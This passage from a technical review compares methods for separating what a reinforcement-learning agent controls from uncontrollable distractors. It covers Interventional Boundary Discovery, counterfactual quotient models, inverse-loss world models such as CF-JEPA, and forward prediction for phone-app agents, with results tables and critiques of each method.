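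The other selection methods did worse than the full observation in most settings, even though the researchers gave them the number of real variables. Fixing the number may have hurt them, because a method that must choose exactly six variables leaves out a real one for every distractor it selects. On reacher_hard, a multi-step inverse model chose four real variables and two distractors, and the return was 28. The two missing real variables are a more likely explanation than the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame, because an agent with all six real variables and six easy distractors scored 748. IBD doesn't have to choose a fixed number of variables, so it can keep a distractor without dropping a real variable.

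### A test with a real confounder

None of these distractors shared a hidden cause with the actions. In a further test, the researchers added a slowly changing hidden signal that could disturb the probe policy's actions, drive 12 extra distractors, or both. Confounding occurs only if it does both. The table gives F1 scores for the selected variables, averaged over three tasks.

| Method | Signal affects neither | Only actions | Only distractors | Both |
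|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inverse model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

With confounding, mutual information selected 8.5 of the 12 extra distractors on average, and the inverse model selected 3.4. Confounding does not explain all of the decline, because mutual information's score had already fallen from 0.92 to 0.72 when the signal disturbed only the actions. The number of extra distractors the inverse model selected varied by task, from 8.4 on walker_walk to none on reacher_hard.

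The result fits the theory of inverse models, whose guarantees require a policy that ignores distractors. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* and note that random actions always satisfy it. But Liu and colleagues trained their inverse model only on the probe runs, while IBD also had the random ones. An inverse model trained on the random runs would have faced no confounding and would probably have scored about 0.87, the inverse model's score when the signal affected only the distractors. The result is therefore strong evidence for randomising actions, but weaker evidence that a statistical test makes better use of random actions than an inverse model does.

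Across the four conditions, 8.7% of the variables IBD selected were distractors, above the 5% target. The usual guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and some distractors here imitate real variables. A stricter correction removed all the false discoveries, and the share of real variables found fell only from 97.5% to 95.4%.

### Random actions on real machines

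IBD's 160 runs add up to 32,000 steps, half of them random. In simulation, this takes two or three minutes on one processor core. A real robot needs much longer, and random actions can break it. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour. Lupu and colleagues reduced the random phase at the start of training from 5,000 steps to 2,000, which take about four minutes, partly to avoid damage. At the same speed, IBD's 16,000 random steps would take about 32 minutes. Someone would also have to return the robot to a starting position for each run, which they designed their walking task to avoid.

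Some machines tolerate random actions better than others. Lamb and colleagues ran a robot arm on random actions for six hours, but the arm had only four actions and moved between nine positions. Their theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover environments where a robot could get permanently stuck or damaged.

IBD works with any distribution of actions that is unrelated to the confounder, so a designer could randomise more gently by using small movements, though their effects would be harder to detect. Lamb and colleagues also tried a method in which the agent takes one random action and then follows a plan to a rarely visited state. The inverse model learns to predict only the random action. This also helps in places that an agent would almost never reach by acting at random.

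If randomising is impossible, recordings of two agents with different habits may be enough to find what an agent controls. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) uses the fact that controllable features change differently in the two sets of recordings, while distractors change in the same way in both. The method doesn't need a record of the actions. In a small artificial test, it identified the controllable feature among 128 candidates with 97.7% accuracy from 1,000 episodes per agent.

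However, the method requires that neither agent's choices depend on the distractors. If one player walks with the spider and another walks against it, you can tell whose recording it is by comparing the player's step with the spider's. The method could then mistake the spider for something the players control.

### Distractors that matter

Levine and colleagues suggest that such a mistake could sometimes be useful. If an expert pays attention to something it can't control, that thing may affect the reward, but IBD would remove it. In the Spiders world, an agent that saw only the variables IBD selects wouldn't see the spider it has to avoid. Liu and colleagues' benchmark can't reveal this problem because they added every distractor themselves and none affects the task. IBD also needs a list of separate variables. The researchers suggest applying it to features a network extracts from images,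 but they haven't tested this.

A real environment may also change while the agent collects data. If an experimenter recorded all the probe runs in the morning and all the random runs in the afternoon, a light sensor by the window would give different readings in the two sets, and IBD might wrongly classify the daylight as something the agent controls. Alternating the two kinds of run would prevent this mistake. It wouldn't help if the agent's abilities changed, for example because a motor wore out or a door locked for good, since no single list of controllable variables would be right for the whole period.

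## Does separating controllable from uncontrollable change improve world models?

Before an agent learns its task, Interventional Boundary Discovery identifies which variables the agent can affect and discards the rest. Researchers have also built this separation into world model training. An ordinary world model learns to predict everything in view, including the weather and passers-by. If the agent's actions don't affect these, predicting them doesn't help it choose an action.

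### Learning only how actions differ

Chen and colleagues designed the Counterfactual Quotient Model to leave out this shared part. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that the spider goes left after every action in one and right after every action in the other. The model treats these forecasts as equal because the difference between them is the same for all actions.

Let F(s, a) be the expected total of some outcome features, such as positions and speeds, over a fixed number of steps, with later steps counting for less. The agent takes action a first and then follows a fixed policy. The model learns

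κ(s, a) = F(s, a) − Σᵦ ρ(b | s) F(s, b)

where the weights ρ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is a many-step form of the mean baseline in the Controlled Effect Network. The last layer of the network does the subtraction, so the effects average to zero even before training. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the same weighted sum of κ gives each action's advantage. The model can therefore rank actions for a reward that it never saw in training.

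The choice of baseline matters less here than for blame. Changing ρ shifts the effects of all actions by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In the bomb example, moving away is one point better than staying, whichever baseline is used.

The model can also handle the spider that an agent must avoid, whereas Interventional Boundary Discovery would hide it. The spider's position remains an input, and only outcomes that all actions share drop out of κ. If a feature records whether the spider touches the agent, and moving away prevents contact, that difference between actions remains in κ.

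### Branches with the same luck

Chen and colleagues clone a simulator to get the outcome of every action from the same state. They make one copy for each first action, then use the same random numbers and the same later actions in all the copies. WhatIf would instead have to infer the shared conditions from a real attempt.

Suppose the outcome after action a is C + Eₐ, where C is the part that the first action doesn't affect. Since the weights add up to 1, centring gives

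(C + Eₐ) − Σᵦ ρ(b | s)(C + Eᵦ) = Eₐ − Σᵦ ρ(b | s) Eᵦ

C disappears from every training example, however large or random it is. If each copy drew its own random numbers, C would cancel only on average. For two outcomes Yₐ and Yᵦ, and with C independent of the other terms in the second case, the variances are

same noise: Var(Yₐ − Yᵦ) = Var(Eₐ − Eᵦ)

separate noise: Var(Yₐ − Yᵦ) = 2 Var(C) + Var(Eₐ − Eᵦ)

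For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of the box's and the spider's positions after 12 steps. The spider's 12 coin flips give its position a variance of 12. The spider therefore adds 24 to the variance of the difference between the two copies' outcomes if they use separate flips, and nothing if they share the same flips.

The cloned copies are true counterfactuals, so they would reveal even the hidden coin that makes the spider respond to the agent, because the spider would go left in one copy and right in the other. But the trained network receives only the state, not the coin. Although its training data is counterfactual, it therefore learns an interventional effect, averaged over heads and tails, which is zero.

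### A test of first actions

Chen and colleagues tested the model on four simulated bodies. They added 64 distractors that no action affects, made them six times larger, and mixed them into every number the model observed, so the model couldn't remove them by ignoring part of its input. All the models that predicted features had the same architecture, which compressed their predictions through eight numbers.

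The table shows how often each model picked the best first action from three or five candidates, for rewards that weren't in its training data. The value network was trained on 32 other rewards, while the quotient model and the world model were trained on none.

| Task | Chance | Quotient model | Ordinary world model | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 100.0% | 25.2% | 99.0% |
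| Reacher | 20% | 95.5% | 26.0% | 85.3% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% |
| Walker | 20% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% |

On Reacher, a two-link arm, the world model's error in predicting the effects of actions was 1.04 and the quotient model's was 0.04, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 1. The distractors made up most of the variation, so training a model to predict everything favored using its eight numbers to represent them. With smaller distractors or more capacity, the gap would probably shrink.

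The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of centring. None of the other models was trained to predict the full 12-step outcomes from the cloned copies without subtracting the average, so some of the gain may come from the cloned data. The value network came close on three tasks, which suggests that training on rewards can also teach a model to ignore distractors.

On Walker, the quotient model barely beat the world model, and its error of 1.05 was slightly higher than the error from predicting no effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of eight numbers. With five actions, the effects in any one state need at most four dimensions, but a walking body touches the ground in many ways, and the dimensions needed may differ between states.

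In these tests, the agent chose only the first action, random actions followed for the rest of the 12 steps, and the rewards were random combinations of the observations, so the scores are not success rates on full tasks. The training method also requires restarting from the same moment with the same noise, which is not possible with a real robot or a fixed set of recordings.

### An inverse loss that prevents collapse

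World models that learn from recordings need another way to separate what the agent controls. *Sensorimotor World Models* trains an encoder with a forward loss and an inverse loss together:

loss = ‖predicted z′ − z′‖² + λ ‖predicted a − a‖²

Here z and z′ are the features before and after the step, and λ is the weight of the inverse loss. The inverse loss is meant to prevent collapse, in which all observations get the same features.

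The paper shows this in a world where the action determines how a single dot moves. With both the forward and inverse losses, almost all the variation in the features lay along two directions, matching the dot's two coordinates. With the forward loss alone, all positions ended up with nearly the same features. In four larger tasks, the features collapsed only partly with the forward loss alone, but planning was much worse than with both losses.

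When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the features still had only two important directions. The second dot doesn't help recover the action, and encoding its unpredictable movement would increase the forward error. This argument is weaker for a distractor that moves predictably, because encoding it adds little error.

Another test used a triangle that moved and rotated. When the agent controlled only the triangle's position, a decoder trained on the features drew a blob in the right place. When the agent also controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The features therefore depended on what the agent could control, even though the images showed the same kind of object.

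The method is sensitive to λ. The best value for a navigation task, 0.1, made the model for Reacher collapse, and the final values ranged from 0.1 to 30. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) used one value of λ throughout, and the model collapsed in two of three Reacher runs. They replaced the inverse loss with a multiple-choice version, in which the network must pick the true action from the N actions in a training batch. If all observations have the same features, the average loss can't fall below log N, the loss from random guessing. None of their three Reacher runs with this version collapsed.

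### Splitting the features in two

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, give the distractors a place of their own. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a kind of network that predicts features instead of pixels. Their encoder produces 192 numbers, of which 128 are meant for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. The training has four parts:

1. Two forward models predict the next features, one for each group. Only the model for the controllable group receives the action.
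2. An inverse loss trains the controllable group to reveal the action.
3. An adversarial loss does the opposite for the other group. A network tries to predict the action from it, while the encoder learns to make that network fail.
4. A further loss keeps both groups spread out in a bell-curve distribution. It comes from LeWorldModel, an earlier design that uses it as the only protection against collapse.

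To act, a planner tries many action sequences in the model, using only the controllable features, and picks one that brings these features close to those of a goal image. The design assumes an exogenous block Markov decision process, in which the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part.

The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table shows success rates with no distractors and with two. LW is LeWorldModel, SM is the sensorimotor model and CF is CF-JEPA.

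| Task | LW, none | SM, none | CF, none | LW, two | SM, two | CF, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube (moving a cube with a gripper) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Two rectangles were enough to ruin LeWorldModel's performance on Reacher and PushT. They hurt the sensorimotor model only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and covers little of the image. On other tasks, CF-JEPA's advantage over the sensorimotor model became clearer with more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and the sensorimotor model 27%. With 32 in TwoRoom, the figures were 82% and 46%.

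Splitting the features seems to hurt performance when there is nothing to filter out. In PushT without distractors, the fourth loss still spreads out the uncontrollable group, so that group has to contain something. Byrd and colleagues suspect that it takes in information about the block, which the planner then can't use. In support of this, the controllable group contained more information about the block's position and angle after training with distractors. The model trained that way also scored 0.87 when tested without distractors, compared with 0.78 for the model trained without them.

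The drop on Reacher from 0.86 to 0.61 may overstate the loss in performance. Byrd and colleagues took the other two models' distractor-free scores from the original papers. When Boylan and Hokamp trained LeWorldModel themselves, it reached only 0.69 on Reacher.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the split. CF-JEPA has both an inverse loss and the loss that spreads out the features, while each competing model has only one. On Reacher with distractors, the sensorimotor model's features collapsed to a single direction, which the spreading loss might have prevented even without a split. Testing a model with both losses and undivided features would show how much the split adds, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

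### When the test doesn't need the camera

On Cube, by contrast, the sensorimotor model scored 0.73 and CF-JEPA 0.70, even with 128 rectangles. Byrd and colleagues found that success didn't change when they moved the camera so the robot was out of view. The actions specify where the gripper should go, and a separate controller computes how to get it there. The planner therefore needs to interpret the goal image but doesn't need the robot's current position.

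This weakens one of the main results for inverse losses. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, the largest gain over LeWorldModel's method was on Cube, where the score rose from 59% to 84%. The gain may show a better encoding of the goal, but it is little evidence of how well the model perceives the robot. Boylan and Hokamp also report that random actions succeed 48% of the time on this task, so part of each score requires no skill.

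Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which a simulated arm moves by setting its joint angles, so the model has to see the arm. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of six centimetres, CF-JEPA scored 0.83 and the sensorimotor model 0.79. With a tolerance of three centimetres, the scores were 0.53 and 0.38, although CF-JEPA's score varied a lot between runs.

None of these tests included a confounder, because the rectangles moved independently of the actions. *Sensorimotor World Models* notes that features may include an uncontrollable distractor if the recorded policy's actions are correlated with it. CF-JEPA's adversarial loss could make this worse. If the encoder were trained on recordings of the player who walks with the spider, it would learn to keep the spider's movement out of the uncontrollable group, even though the player doesn't control the spider.

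### The block that actions barely move

An inverse loss can also produce features that poorly capture things that matter to the task. In PushT, the agent has to turn the block to the right angle, but most actions only move the agent. Boylan and Hokamp tested how well a linear probe could recover the block's angle from the features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 with their inverse loss and 0.79 with LeWorldModel's method. The success rates were 87% and 93%. *Sensorimotor World Models* found a similar gap in the angle scores, 0.66 versus 0.93.

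As with the pushed box, the inverse loss does little to make the encoder represent the block accurately. The forward loss doesn't help much either, because the encoder can avoid prediction errors about the block's angle by leaving the angle out.

The inverse loss did better in a scene where one robot arm could move a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. Boylan and Hokamp's model succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 58% for LeWorldModel and 52% for random actions. They think several controllable objects may be harder to represent if the features also have to fit a bell curve, but more accurate short-term predictions could also explain the gain.

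### Forward prediction for computer use

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *UI-Oceanus* that forward prediction worked better than inverse prediction for agents that operate phone apps. Programs interacted at random with small apps inside WeChat and recorded 20.8 million steps, which the researchers filtered to 3.4 million. They further trained existing vision-language models on these steps, then trained each model on 8,000 examples of real tasks.

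The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action on new tasks. The first column of scores is an average over the three models.

| Further training | Average | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 47.9% | 57.3% | 47.7% |
| Forward: describe the next screen | 54.4% | 52.7% | 60.0% | 50.6% |
| Backward: describe the previous screen | 52.2% | 50.4% | 58.7% | 47.5% |
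| Inverse: give the exact action | 48.2% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| Inverse: describe the action in words | 49.3% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.0% |

Training the models to infer the exact action left all three performing worse than they did without further training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models learned little from each example because an action is only a few words or coordinates long, whereas a description of the next screen contains much more information. They also suggest that inferring the action was too easy, since the training loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

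The case against inverse prediction is weaker when the model describes the action in words. In that setting, two of the three models did slightly better than they did without further training, and the low average comes entirely from the third. Wu and colleagues tested each objective separately, so their results don't show whether adding an inverse loss to a forward one would help.

These findings are compatible with those from robot simulations because the forward models predict different things. In UI-Oceanus, the target is a written description that a larger model produced from the real next screen. The agent can't make this target easier by changing its own features, so it needs no protection against collapse. The agent also starts from a model that can already interpret images. Much of what changes on an app's screen is probably a response to the user, which leaves fewer distractors to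 filter out.

### Rivals or complements

In a model that learns its own features, the two losses complement each other. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the weight of the inverse loss on PushT. Without this loss, the model nearly collapsed and almost never succeeded. It performed well over a wide range of weights, but performance fell when the weight was very large.

The model also did better when the inverse loss required the network to recover the action from the difference z′ − z. It succeeded in 89% of attempts, compared with 76% when the network received z and z′ separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate features allow a shortcut, because the next observation's features can contain hints about the action that have little to do with the change. Subtraction makes these hints harder to use.

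There is also a mathematical link between the two kinds of prediction. Chen and colleagues show that their effects could in principle come from an inverse model, without cloning a simulator. For an outcome z, Bayes' rule gives

P(z | s, a) / P(z | s) − 1 = P(a | s, z) / ρ(a | s) − 1

where ρ is now the probability of choosing each action. The left side compares forward predictions. The right side is the ratio from hindsight credit assignment, which uses an inverse model. In the grid world with three equally likely actions, the box moves 90% of the time after "left" and 30% of the time on average, so the left side is 0.9/0.3 − 1 = 2. If the box moved, the action was certainly "left", so the right side is 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2 as well. For the spider, both sides are zero.

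Chen and colleagues haven't tested this version. It requires asking about the box separately, because an inverse model that sees the whole next observation may ignore the box, while a forward model that has to predict the box's next position can't.

An inverse loss is therefore most useful if the encoder must learn from scratch and much of the image is irrelevant. Forward prediction of a fixed target is better if the target already contains what matters, as the descriptions of app screens do. If a simulator can restart from the same moment with the same noise, directly comparing the resulting branches removes even distractors that fill most of the observation.
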